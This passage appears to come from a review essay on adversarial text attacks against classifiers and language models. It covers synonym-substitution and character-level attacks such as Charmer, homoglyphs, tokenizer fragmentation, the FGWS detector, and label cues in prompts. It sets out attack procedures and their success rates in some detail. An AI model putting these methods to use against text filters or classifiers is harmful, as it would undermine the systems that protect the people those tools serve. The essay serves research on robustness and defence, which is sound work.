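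The next table converts their average logarithms back into typical counts. It also gives the accuracy under attack of the classifier, a RoBERTa model that scored 93.4% on IMDB and 94.9% on SST before any changes:

| Texts and attack | Count of original words | Count of replacements | Count of replacements seen in training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, random synonyms | 2,000 | 30 | 80 | 87.3% |
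| IMDB, genetic | 670 | 40 | 55 | 47.7% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 990 | 80 | 150 | 41.0% |
| SST, random synonyms | 220 | 8 | 55 | 87.2% |
| SST, genetic | 80 | 7 | 37 | 40.8% |
| SST, PWWS | 120 | 18 | 55 | 57.4% |

In every row, the replacements are much rarer than the words they replaced. The fourth column leaves out replacements that never occurred in the training data. Without them, the frequency gap remains large on IMDB, but on SST much of it comes from these unseen words. Near-synonym attacks therefore partly exploit the same weakness as misspellings, because they use words that the classifier learned little or nothing about from its labelled data.

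The random synonyms show that rarity alone is not enough to cause errors. They were about as rare as the genetic attack's replacements and rarer than those of PWWS, but they reduced accuracy by only six to eight points. An attack can end up with rare words without selecting for rarity, because a common word's synonyms are usually less common. Unlike random substitution, the effective attacks test candidates on the classifier and keep those that mislead it.

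When Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements as frequent as the original words, the attacks became much weaker. The rarity of the replacements may contribute to the errors, but the restriction also left the attacks with fewer candidates.

### Detecting an attack by word frequency

Mozes and colleagues turned the difference in frequency into a detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS). It replaces rare words with more common ones and checks whether the classifier changes its mind:

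1. Mark every word whose training frequency is below a threshold δ.
2. For each marked word, collect synonyms from WordNet and nearby words from a table of vectors.
3. Substitute the most frequent of these if it is more frequent than the marked word.
4. Compare the classifier's probability for its original prediction *y* before and after the substitutions, and flag the text as an attack if *f*(*X*)*_y* − *f*(*X*′)*_y* > γ.

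For example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa called negative with 56.3% probability. The detector changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet". RoBERTa then called the review positive with 99.9% probability, so its probability for "negative" fell by about 56 points.

Mozes and colleagues set γ so that the detector would flag at most 10% of ordinary texts in the data they used for tuning. The table shows its results on the test data, where "accuracy restored" is the classifier's accuracy on the attacked texts after the detector's substitutions:

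| Texts and attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy restored | Successful attacks detected | Ordinary texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic | 47.7% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 41.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 9.3% |
| SST, genetic | 40.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 11.4% |
| SST, PWWS | 57.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 11.4% |

On these four tests, FGWS restored more accuracy than an earlier detector built from two BERT models, although the two detectors caught about the same share of genetic attacks on SST. The paper's headline F₁ score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of flagged texts that were attacks, is 91.4%. But Mozes and colleagues measured it on a simple attack that they had also used to tune the detector. On the genetic attack and PWWS, F₁ was between 68% and 85%.

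All of these F₁ scores come from sets with equal numbers of ordinary and altered texts. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 IMDB reviews had been altered by the genetic attack and had fooled the classifier. The detector would catch about 82 of them but also flag about 920 ordinary reviews, so more than nine in ten flagged reviews would be false alarms. With a stricter γ, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

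An experiment by Mozes and colleagues on older word-level networks helps separate the effect of unseen words from that of rare ones. They replaced only unseen words, each with a random related word that occurred in training. For an LSTM under the genetic attack on IMDB, this raised accuracy from 1.2% to 10.9%, while FGWS raised it to 54.9%. Unseen words therefore seem to explain only a small part of the damage. But FGWS also chose its substitutes more carefully, which may explain some of its advantage.

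FGWS fails to detect an attack when the harmful replacements are common words. In "the spark of special anime magic here is unmistakable and hard to resist", PWWS changed "magic" to "deception", "hard" to "laborious" and "resist" to "hold". FGWS left all three replacements unchanged and changed "unmistakable" to "subtle", and the prediction stayed negative. It is also doubtful that the classifier failed here, since a review that mentions a film's deception differs in meaning from one that praises its magic.

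### Do readers still give the same label?

The attacks' developers tested whether the meaning survives on small samples. The tests differ in design, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews. Jin and colleagues had two native speakers label a mix of original and altered sentences, and measured how often the label stayed the same. Li, Ma and colleagues took the majority label from three people. The test of *TF-Attack* (2024), a later attack on large language models, used ten crowd workers.

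| Attack and texts | Result on original texts | Result on altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic, IMDB | – | 92.3% of responses matched the original label |
| TextFooler, MR | – | 92% agreement with the label for the original |
| TextFooler, SNLI | – | 85% agreement with the label for the original |
| BERT-Attack, IMDB | 91% correct | 85% correct |
| BERT-Attack, MultiNLI | 90% correct | 70% correct |
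| *TF-Attack*, IMDB | 93% correct | 87% correct |

For film reviews, readers usually kept the original label. The results for sentence pairs are less reassuring, because a slight change in meaning can alter whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid running. The hypothesis "a kid is running" follows from it, but if the attack changes "kid" to "girl", the correct label becomes neutral. The fall from 90% to 70% on MultiNLI suggests that readers no longer accepted the original label for a substantial share of BERT-Attack's altered texts. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the fall to the many words that premises and hypotheses share, because changing those words confuses readers.

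Ratings of similarity are harder to interpret. Alzantot and colleagues had volunteers rate pairs of original and altered reviews from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the middle of the scale, though the researchers call the difference small. Jin and colleagues' judges rated each pair as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

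### Asking whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues objected to asking people how similar the two texts are. Sentences that share most of their words look similar even if they mean different things, so the question makes attacks that change only a few words look better than they are. They instead showed crowd workers both texts with the differences highlighted and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each combination of attack and dataset, ten workers judged each of 100 successful attacks.

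TextFooler's texts received an average rating of 3.28 for preserving meaning, and the genetic attack's received 2.70. Both were below the minimum of 4, or "agree", that Morris and colleagues had proposed. In one TextFooler example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, but many readers would also consider the new text negative.

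Morris and colleagues also checked whether the altered texts looked natural. A grammar checker found more errors than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural noun, which occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts. When workers were asked whether single sentences from MR were real or computer-altered, they judged 57% of TextFooler's sentences to be altered, compared with 19% of the originals.

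They then built TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with stricter rules. They asked people whether one word could generally replace another without changing a sentence's meaning and, based on the answers, required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the words. They report TextFooler's threshold as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7. After a second survey, they set a minimum sentence similarity of 0.98, measured with a different encoder. TFAdjusted also rejects any replacement that adds a grammatical error.

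| Texts | Meaning preserved: TextFooler / TFAdjusted | Attack success: TextFooler / TFAdjusted | TFAdjusted without word threshold | TFAdjusted without sentence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 / 4.06 | 85.0% / 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp | 3.05 / 3.94 | 93.2% / 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| MR | 3.37 / 4.18 | 86.6% / 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| SNLI | – | 94.5% / 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |

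On every dataset, the stricter rules reduced the success rate by more than 70 percentage points. On MR, this left BERT with an accuracy under attack of about 77% instead of 11.5%. The word threshold stopped the most attacks (see the last two columns). Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even though every altered review had a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. As with TextBugger, high similarity is weak evidence that a long review has kept its meaning. Removing the grammar check made almost no difference.

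Morris and colleagues also found that the genetic attack's search beats TextFooler's when both follow the same rules. On MR, under TextFooler's original rules, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's on 91.1%. Under the stricter rules, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than the genetic attack because it accepted looser replacements. However, its search needed only 77 queries per text under its original rules, compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

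### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

Some readers kept the original label on about nine in ten reviews, while others doubted that the meaning had survived. Both groups may have been right, because a review can lose some of its meaning and remain clearly positive. The definition of an adversarial example given at the start requires only that readers would still assign the original label. Morris and colleagues set a stricter condition because these attacks claimed to preserve meaning.

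TextFooler's success rate depends heavily on which altered sentences count as valid. The attack succeeded on 86.6% of the MR sentences that BERT had classified correctly. If 8% of these successes changed the label for a reader, as Jin and colleagues' test suggests, excluding them would still leave a rate of about 80%. The rate is 10.6% when the altered sentences must satisfy Morris and colleagues' rules.

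The estimate of 80% is probably too high, because Jin and colleagues' readers judged sentences altered to fool an LSTM, and fooling BERT required more replacements. Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen attacks on BERT, nine of which succeeded. In one, a cast's "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals". In another, a story "powerful enough" to leave the screen sizzling became "pompous enough". A reader could easily call both altered reviews negative. Other replacements, such as "clever bits" becoming "clever smithereens", sound odd but don't change the review's sentiment.

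The 10.6% could be too low, because a threshold that raises the average rating above 4 excludes some replacements that readers would have accepted, and a search with a better source of synonyms might find more. Morris and colleagues point out that their rules don't suit every situation. A student disguising a plagiarised essay needs good grammar, for instance, while people who share illegal documents don't mind visible alterations if they can still understand the text.

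Later attackers responded mainly by trying to produce better replacements. *BAE* reports that readers found its texts more grammatical than TextFooler's, and Liu, Lu and colleagues claim better quality with comparable validity. *TF-Attack*'s crowd workers rated the altered texts at most 0.3 points less fluent than the originals. But before averaging the ratings, *TF-Attack* removed those that differed widely, which may have hidden cases where readers disagreed about the meaning.

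*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compares adversarial examples written by people with machine-generated ones. Crowd workers rated each text's sentiment on a five-point scale, rather than its similarity to the original, which directly tests whether the label survived. A separate group rated naturalness, also on a five-point scale, which prevents an odd phrase from influencing both answers.

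The disagreement also appears in how researchers describe BERT. *Breaking BERT* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Hauser and colleagues as evidence that BERT is difficult to attack, and in the same passage repeats the TextFooler paper's claim that its attack cut BERT's accuracy by a factor of five to seven.

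## Altered spelling when there is no unknown token, 2021 to 2026

The misspelling attacks of 2018 relied mostly on turning a word into the unknown token, which erased it. Models with subword or byte inputs rarely use this token. In these models, a misspelling instead causes fragmentation, replacing one familiar token with several unusual ones.

Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2019 that this could be just as damaging, since one edit per review cut BERT's accuracy in half. But their search tried every permitted edit, which is slow on long texts, and their word recognizer restored much of the lost accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that character-level attacks then received less attention, partly because researchers thought they were easy to defend against. They revived the approach in 2024 with Charmer. When Charmer was also allowed to change first letters, it defeated the recognizer.

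### How Charmer finds an edit

Charmer treats insertions, deletions and substitutions as one operation. It adds an empty slot before, between and after the characters of a text, so "dull" becomes "_d_u_l_l_", which has nine positions. Every edit then changes the content of one position. Putting "x" in the empty slot after "u" gives "duxll", emptying the position that holds "u" gives "dll", and replacing "u" with "o" gives "doll".

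A text of *m* characters has 2*m* + 1 positions. SST sentences have about 214 on average, and Charmer's alphabet for SST contains 55 characters. Trying every character and a deletion at every position would take about 214 × 56, or 12,000, queries for a single edit. Charmer narrows the choice first:

1. Put a space in each position in turn, or remove the space if there already is one, and query the classifier.
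2. Keep the 20 positions where this does the most damage.
3. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet and a deletion.
4. Keep the most damaging version. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise, repeat the process on the edited text.

Damage here means the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so the attack succeeds when it reaches zero. If a space inside "dull" lowered a review's "negative" score from 0.90 to 0.60, while a space inside "plot" lowered it only to 0.88, Charmer would look for the best edit inside "dull".

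This takes about 214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 queries per edit, a ninth of the full search. Charmer remeasures the positions after each edit, because an edit can change which position matters next. It makes up to 10 edits, or 20 on AG News. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only the best position.

### One or two characters against BERT

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with earlier attacks on BERT models trained for five classification tasks. Two of the datasets are new here. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another. Each cell gives the attack success rate and, in brackets, the average number of character edits:

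| Texts | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Pruthi and colleagues' search | TextFooler | Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.4% (3.7) | 68.5% (6.0) | 90.9% (2.2) | 95.2% (17.2) | 100% (1.5) |
| AG News | 60.5% (11.8) | 50.9% (19.8) | 90.0% (6.3) | 79.0% (53.2) | 98.5% (3.7) |
| MultiNLI | 84.9% (2.3) | 85.4% (4.2) | 57.6% (1.3) | 92.3% (9.8) | 100% (1.1) |
| QNLI | 71.6% (4.5) | 75.8% (8.2) | 17.7% (1.6) | 80.6% (23.4) | 97.7% (1.9) |
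| RTE | 65.7% (1.6) | 74.1% (3.4) | 62.2% (1.2) | 79.6% (7.4) | 97.0% (1.6) |

Charmer beat TextFooler by 5 to 20 points while changing far fewer characters. On AG News, it took 8.7 seconds per item, compared with 49.5 for Pruthi and colleagues' search.

Most of Charmer's improvement on SST comes from its search, though some of its advantage could come from looser rules, which let it edit any character and put punctuation anywhere. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues made it follow Pruthi and colleagues' rules on SST, it still succeeded on 96.7% of sentences, with 1.9 edits on average.

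With so few edits, most altered texts remain easy to understand. Charmer most often inserts punctuation marks and other symbols, as in "for$ce" for "force". But changing a single character can damage the meaning. In one MultiNLI hypothesis, articles on a website "are not able to be searched", and Charmer changed "not" to "Got". Many readers would guess the original word, but some might not, and the label depends on the negation.

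Texts that fooled one model were much less likely to fool another, and neither Charmer's texts nor TextFooler's transferred clearly better. Misspellings transferred more easily between the word-level models of 2018, which all had an unknown token.

### From BERT to Llama 2

Charmer also works on a language model used as a classifier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put each text inside an instruction and compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels as its next token. They tested Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Meta released in 2023. Because each query to such a model takes a lot of computation, they used Charmer-Fast and first masked whole tokens to find the important ones.

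| Texts | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | TextFooler | Charmer-Fast (edits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 50.8% | 41.9% | 85.8% | 95.5% (2.6) |
| QNLI | 49.9% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 93.5% (2.4) |
| RTE | 51.0% | 79.6% | 86.4% | 97.1% (1.7) |

The paper's claim of more than 95% success on every benchmark is slightly too strong, because the rate on QNLI was lower. Still, a model about 60 times the size of BERT-base was nearly as easy to mislead with two or three characters. The attack needs the label probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not display.

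### Counting the unknown tokens

Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked whether these attacks still depended on the unknown token by counting the altered texts that contained it. Eight of the eleven attacks they compared on BERT, including DeepWordBug and TextFooler, produced no unknown tokens on any dataset. Charmer and Charmer-Fast produced them only on QNLI, in 10.8% and 9.5% of the texts, respectively.

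The QNLI texts include rare symbols, such as the sign for the Mongolian tugrik, that BERT's vocabulary lacks. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed these symbols from Charmer's alphabet, its success rate stayed at 97.7%, so Charmer did not need the unknown token. In 2018, DeepWordBug's developers attributed its success to the unknown token, but it fooled BERT on 81% of SST sentences without producing one.

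The exception was TextBugger, which produced unknown tokens in 17% to 50% of its altered texts. Its printed examples contain characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" in "researcher", which probably cause many of the unknown tokens. If BERT's tokenizer cannot match part of a word to its vocabulary, it replaces the whole word with the unknown token, so one look-alike character can cause the problem that subword tokens were supposed to prevent.

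### Alterations that readers cannot see

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested homoglyphs, invisible characters, and control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. They found that one change could significantly reduce the performance of a vulnerable model, and that three could make most models practically useless, including commercial systems from Microsoft and Google. The altered text looks the same to readers, so they have no reason to change their label. The results are therefore easier to interpret than those for near-synonyms, where the meaning may have changed.

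A byte-level tokenizer, such as RoBERTa's, can encode a homoglyph without the unknown token, but it splits the word around the foreign letter into unusual pieces. *TinyAttack* (2026) extends research on lookalike characters to stylized ones, in both open and closed language models.

### How many tokens a misspelling changes

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measures fragmentation by comparing token sequences before and after random errors. Its token-edit distance is the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the original number of tokens. If a tokenizer has one token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", the misspelling requires two changes, a replacement and an insertion, while deleting the word requires one.

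Tao and colleagues either deleted each word with a probability of 10% or replaced each character with a random one at the same probability:

| Tokenizer | Distance, words deleted | Distance, characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM and BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
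| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

(The ratios come from unrounded distances.)

Tao and colleagues describe these ratios as comparing the effect of a single character edit with that of a word edit, but the two kinds of error affect different numbers of words. If every character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one error, while deleting words at the same rate removes only 10% of them. For single edits, they report that changing a character alters 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and deleting a word alters 1.0 to 1.7. A misspelling does disturb more tokens than a deletion, but the difference is much smaller than it appears in the table.

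The number of changed tokens also overstates the harm from misspellings. When Tao and colleagues compared word and character errors with the same token-edit distance, the word errors moved a model's representation of the sentence about three times as far. A likely reason is that the model can still use the remaining letters of a misspelled word but has none to use when a word is deleted.

### Different tokenizers, different damage

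The effect of a misspelling depends strongly on the tokenizer. Tao and colleagues tested nine models that convert sentences into vectors by having them rate how similar two sentences are. All nine kept 87% to 89% of their original score when 10% of the words were deleted, but 51% to 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced. Results varied much less among models that shared a tokenizer.

In another experiment, Tao and colleagues kept the share of altered characters fixed but grouped the errors into longer runs. Adjacent errors damage fewer words than scattered ones, so the token-edit distance fell from 0.73 to 0.36. The variation between models also fell, from 14.3% of the average score to 5.6%. This is good evidence that models react differently to misspellings partly because their tokenizers split the misspelled words differently.

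Fragmentation cannot affect a model that takes single characters as input. Tao and colleagues gave one such model, CANINE, the same additional training as three subword models. With 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on the similarity task, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%.

Pruthi and colleagues found that their character-level classifier was the easiest to fool, but they searched for the worst error, while Tao and colleagues averaged over random ones. Both results can hold because a model can handle most misspellings well and still leave an attacker many different inputs to try, which Pruthi and colleagues called sensitivity. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reading characters.

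### Random errors in classification

The same paper tests ordinary text classification with two language models from 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives their accuracy after further training on unaltered text:

| Characters replaced | 1.5B, AG News | 1.5B, SST | 7B, AG News | 7B, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% | 76% | 91% |
| 10% | 67% | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| 20% | 62% | 71% | 76% | 71% |
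| 30% | 46% | 57% | 61% | 55% |

Replacing a tenth of the characters had no visible effect on news classification, even though it must have damaged a large share of the words. A news item usually contains many words that suggest its topic, so some are likely to survive. The sentiment of a short SST sentence may depend on one or two words, and at the highest error rate both models were only slightly better than guessing. Both were also poor news classifiers before any characters were replaced, compared with the 94% that BERT achieved in Jin and colleagues' tests.

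Charmer changed BERT's label on 98.5% of news items with an average of 3.7 edits. The models differ, but such a large contrast suggests that the choice of edits matters far more than their number, as it did with word-level models.

### Random errors in questions and arithmetic

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested newer models with fewer errors, though not on text classification. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, PIQA asks how to achieve a practical goal, HellaSwag asks for the best continuation of a text, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. Zhu and colleagues altered 10% of the words, changing a letter to its keyboard neighbour or swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, they added fillers such as "um". These are averages for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

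| Task | Unaltered | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86% | 77% | 79% | 86% |
| PIQA | 80% | 63% | 63% | 79% |
| HellaSwag | 62% | 48% | 47% | 62% |
| GSM8K | 69% | 56% | 44% | 68% |

BoolQ, which is closest to classification because it has two fixed answers, was the least affected. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, was more robust. On 100 items per task, keyboard errors lowered its scores on BoolQ and GSM8K by one point each. Swapped letters left its BoolQ score stable but lowered its GSM8K score by 13 points.

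Keyboard errors also lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Averaged over the four tasks, it fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when the model answered directly, and from 90.5% to 75.8% when it reasoned at length first. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the evidence is thin because they used only 100 items per task. When answering directly, GPT-5.4 scored higher on HellaSwag with swapped letters (86%) than without them (83%), which shows how much results from such small samples can vary.

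### How much of the damage comes from fragmentation?

Misspellings make a text longer in tokens as well as less familiar, so Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 arithmetic problems in several versions, one of them padded with neutral words to match the token count of the misspelled versions:

| Version | Tokens | Share of fragmented tokens | Accuracy |
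|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 59 | 0% | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 1.0% | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 1.0% | 66.2% |
| Keyboard errors | 62 | 8.0% | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 7.9% | 68.2% |

Zhu and colleagues treat the two-point difference between padding and keyboard errors as evidence that fragmentation causes the loss, but a difference that small on 500 problems could easily be chance. Swapped letters caused just as much fragmentation, yet the model scored higher with them than with padding. The results are also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which keyboard errors at the same rate reduced this model's accuracy to 51.8% and swapped letters reduced it to 42.0%.

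The relationship was clearer in 4,160 cases where a model had answered the unaltered question correctly. A one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer, and almost tripled them once the analysis accounted for the number of added tokens. However, the analysis pools four error rates, and higher rates both fragment more words and destroy more information. Fragmentation may therefore partly measure how badly the text was damaged.

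More fragmentation doesn't always mean more errors. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 arithmetic problems, adding errors like those made by software that reads scanned pages. At the higher of two error rates, 15.4% of the tokens were fragments, but accuracy was 93%, compared with 95% on the original problems. Swapping letters produced only 4.8% fragments but reduced accuracy to 79%. They suggest that the scanning errors produced pieces the model had often seen.

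The location of an error mattered most. When swapped characters changed a number in an arithmetic problem, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when no number changed. But changing "48" to "84" creates a different problem, and a model that solves the new problem correctly has not been misled in the sense of an adversarial example. Part of the drop on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence about the effect of misspelled words.

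Zhu and colleagues also used problems that contain an irrelevant sentence. Misspelling the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for an equally long irrelevant part. This resembles classification, where DeepWordBug and Charmer succeed by finding the few places where edits matter.

### What the fragments do inside a model

A Transformer uses attention to pass information between tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that misspelled words often received a larger share of attention than their share of the tokens. When they reduced the attention to unusual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell further, by as much as 31 points on arithmetic. The model was evidently using these tokens to work out the intended words.

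They then tried to recover the lost accuracy in four models by copying internal values from the unaltered problem into the processing of the misspelled one. Restoring only the original attention pattern significantly lowered accuracy in three of the four, and restoring only the original token vectors significantly raised it in one. Correct attention seems to help little if it leads the model to the wrong pieces. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. The fourth, Qwen3.5-9B, had lost too little accuracy for a reliable estimate.

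Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied how models put such pieces back together. They gave language models correctly spelled questions with every character as a separate token and no marked word boundaries. The models had learned from ordinary subword tokens, so this was an extreme form of fragmentation. The tasks were four sets of multiple-choice questions, not text classification:

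| Model | Loss of accuracy | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.5 to 7.8 points | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3 to 9.1 points | 51% to 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8 to 35.8 points | 56% to 71% |

To calculate the last column, Yang and colleagues took the vector at each character position after each layer and looked up the five vocabulary entries that matched it best. If *T* is the set of tokens the question would normally have and *P* the set of all entries found in this way, the recovery score is

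*R* = |*T* ∩ *P*| / |*T*|

Suppose a question would normally have four different tokens, "What", "is", "natural" and "gas". If the lists contain all except "is", the score is 3/4, or 75%. The table gives the highest score at any layer.

A high score shows that the network has formed something close to the original token, even though the input didn't contain it. But the score can't explain the differences between model families, because Llama recovered at least as many words as Qwen and lost far more accuracy. Yang and colleagues emphasize recovery in the early layers, which was associated with smaller losses within a model family. Larger models also lost less accuracy. On the easiest question set, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion.

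Yang and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the models use the recovered words. They first subtracted the part of each character's vector that pointed towards the original token. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers and hardly changed when they started late. Starting early also alters more layers, which may explain some of the difference. They then blocked attention between characters of the same word. Doing this in the first five layers reduced the recovery score in every model, so the models appear to do much of the assembly in the early layers.

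Yang and colleagues also split words into random fragments from the vocabulary and found similar patterns of recovery. This is closer to what happens to a misspelled word, but the letters were still correct. If "awful" becomes "awxful", the network has to combine the pieces and ignore the "x". The study offers a plausible reason why language models cope with many typing errors, but it did not test such errors. An attack such as Charmer can still search for misspellings that a model fails to interpret.

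### Tokens that training left out

A string can also be in the vocabulary but almost absent from the training data. Developers often build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection and rare in the second gets its own token, but training hardly adjusts that token's vector. The best-known example of such an under-trained token is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own entry in GPT-2's vocabulary.

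Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to use a model's weights to find tokens that rarely appeared in its training data. In models with separate vector tables for input and output, they look for unusually short input vectors. In models that use one table for both, they look for vectors similar to those of tokens known to be unused. They then check the candidates by prompting the model to repeat them. The model often cannot reproduce such a token and may output something unrelated. They found these tokens in a wide range of models.

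These tests involve repeating a token, not classifying text, so they don't show that an under-trained token can change a classifier's label. It would also be difficult to replace an important word with one, because readers can recognize "awful" in "awfull" but not in "SolidGoldMagikarp". An attacker would instead have to add the token to the text, as with a trigger.

The closest evidence on under-trained tokens is the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", whose words were rare in the labelled film reviews. But the classifier started with pretrained vectors for those words, whereas an under-trained token's vector would be poorly trained from the start.

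## Label cues in pretrained models, 2023 to 2026

In 2018, researchers found label cues in classifiers whose weights had been trained on thousands of labelled examples. A large language model can instead classify a text using a few labelled examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Its weights stay fixed, so one might expect it to learn fewer of a dataset's accidental patterns.

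### Cues planted in a prompt

To test this, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, used prompts that contained four labelled examples. They added the same cue to the end of every example with one label, then to test texts with a different label. For instance, if "This is a shortcut." follows the positive reviews in the prompt, it also follows the negative reviews in the test. A model that relies on the cue will call those negative reviews positive.

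The cue was either that sentence or a common word. GPT-2 large lost the most accuracy to the word, falling from 63.3% to 12.2% on SST, far below guessing. The OPT models, which Meta released in 2022, were better classifiers and lost less. These are their averages over SST, MR, a set of product reviews and a set of offensive posts:

| Model | Accuracy without cues | Points lost to the cue word | Points lost to the cue sentence |
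|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The models must have connected the cues in the prompt with those in the test texts, because neither explains these losses alone. On the review datasets, adding cues only to the prompt changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points, and adding them only to the test texts changed it by less than 4.

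Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to follow cues, but the averages give this little support. The loss from the sentence cue hardly varies with model size, and only the largest model stands out on the word cue. They also compare GPT-2 large with GPT-2 base, but the smaller model performed at about chance even without cues. In another task, the models had to extract a film director's name, which the prompt's examples marked with a cue. When the cue marked an actor's name instead, a cue word lowered OPT-1.3B's score by 15.6 points and OPT-13B's by only 6.6. It is safer to conclude that these models were not immune even at 13 billion parameters. The experiment can't settle the question for the much larger models of 2026.

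In a prompt with eight examples, a cue that appeared in one example did more damage than a cue that appeared in four. One example is too few to establish a correlation, so the models may have been repeating the label of the example most similar to the new text. Adding more examples to the prompt reduced the losses, but choosing examples that worked well on ordinary texts did not help.

### Cues in data written by language models

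Developers increasingly use language models to write training data, which could remove cues that came from the habits of crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions and all of its development captions. The new hypotheses shared few words with the originals, so the models had not simply copied SNLI.

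Proebsting and Poliak then trained naive Bayes and BERT classifiers on the hypotheses alone, the test that had exposed SNLI's cues in 2018:

| Hypotheses used for training | Hypotheses used for testing | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | SNLI's workers | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 85% | 91% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 80% | 86% |
| SNLI's workers | GPT-4 | 82% | 88% |
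| GPT-4 | SNLI's workers | 51% | 65% |

The model-written hypotheses revealed their labels more often than the human-written ones did. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, which is over a fifth of all its contradictions if the three labels were about equally common. Like "sleeping" in SNLI, swimming contradicts most captions, so these labels were usually correct. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's sentence pairs by hand and agreed with 94.3% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI.

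Most surprisingly, classifiers trained on the workers' hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new ones by the workers (fifth row), so GPT-4 must have used many of the same cues, and more consistently. "Outdoors" pointed to entailment 97% of the time, "for" to neutral 89% and "sleeping" to contradiction 91%. GPT-4 might have learned these cues from SNLI, which is public, and low word overlap doesn't rule that out. The cues might also have come from the prompt, which contained many of the give-away words for all three models.

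### How a cue changes a word's neighbours

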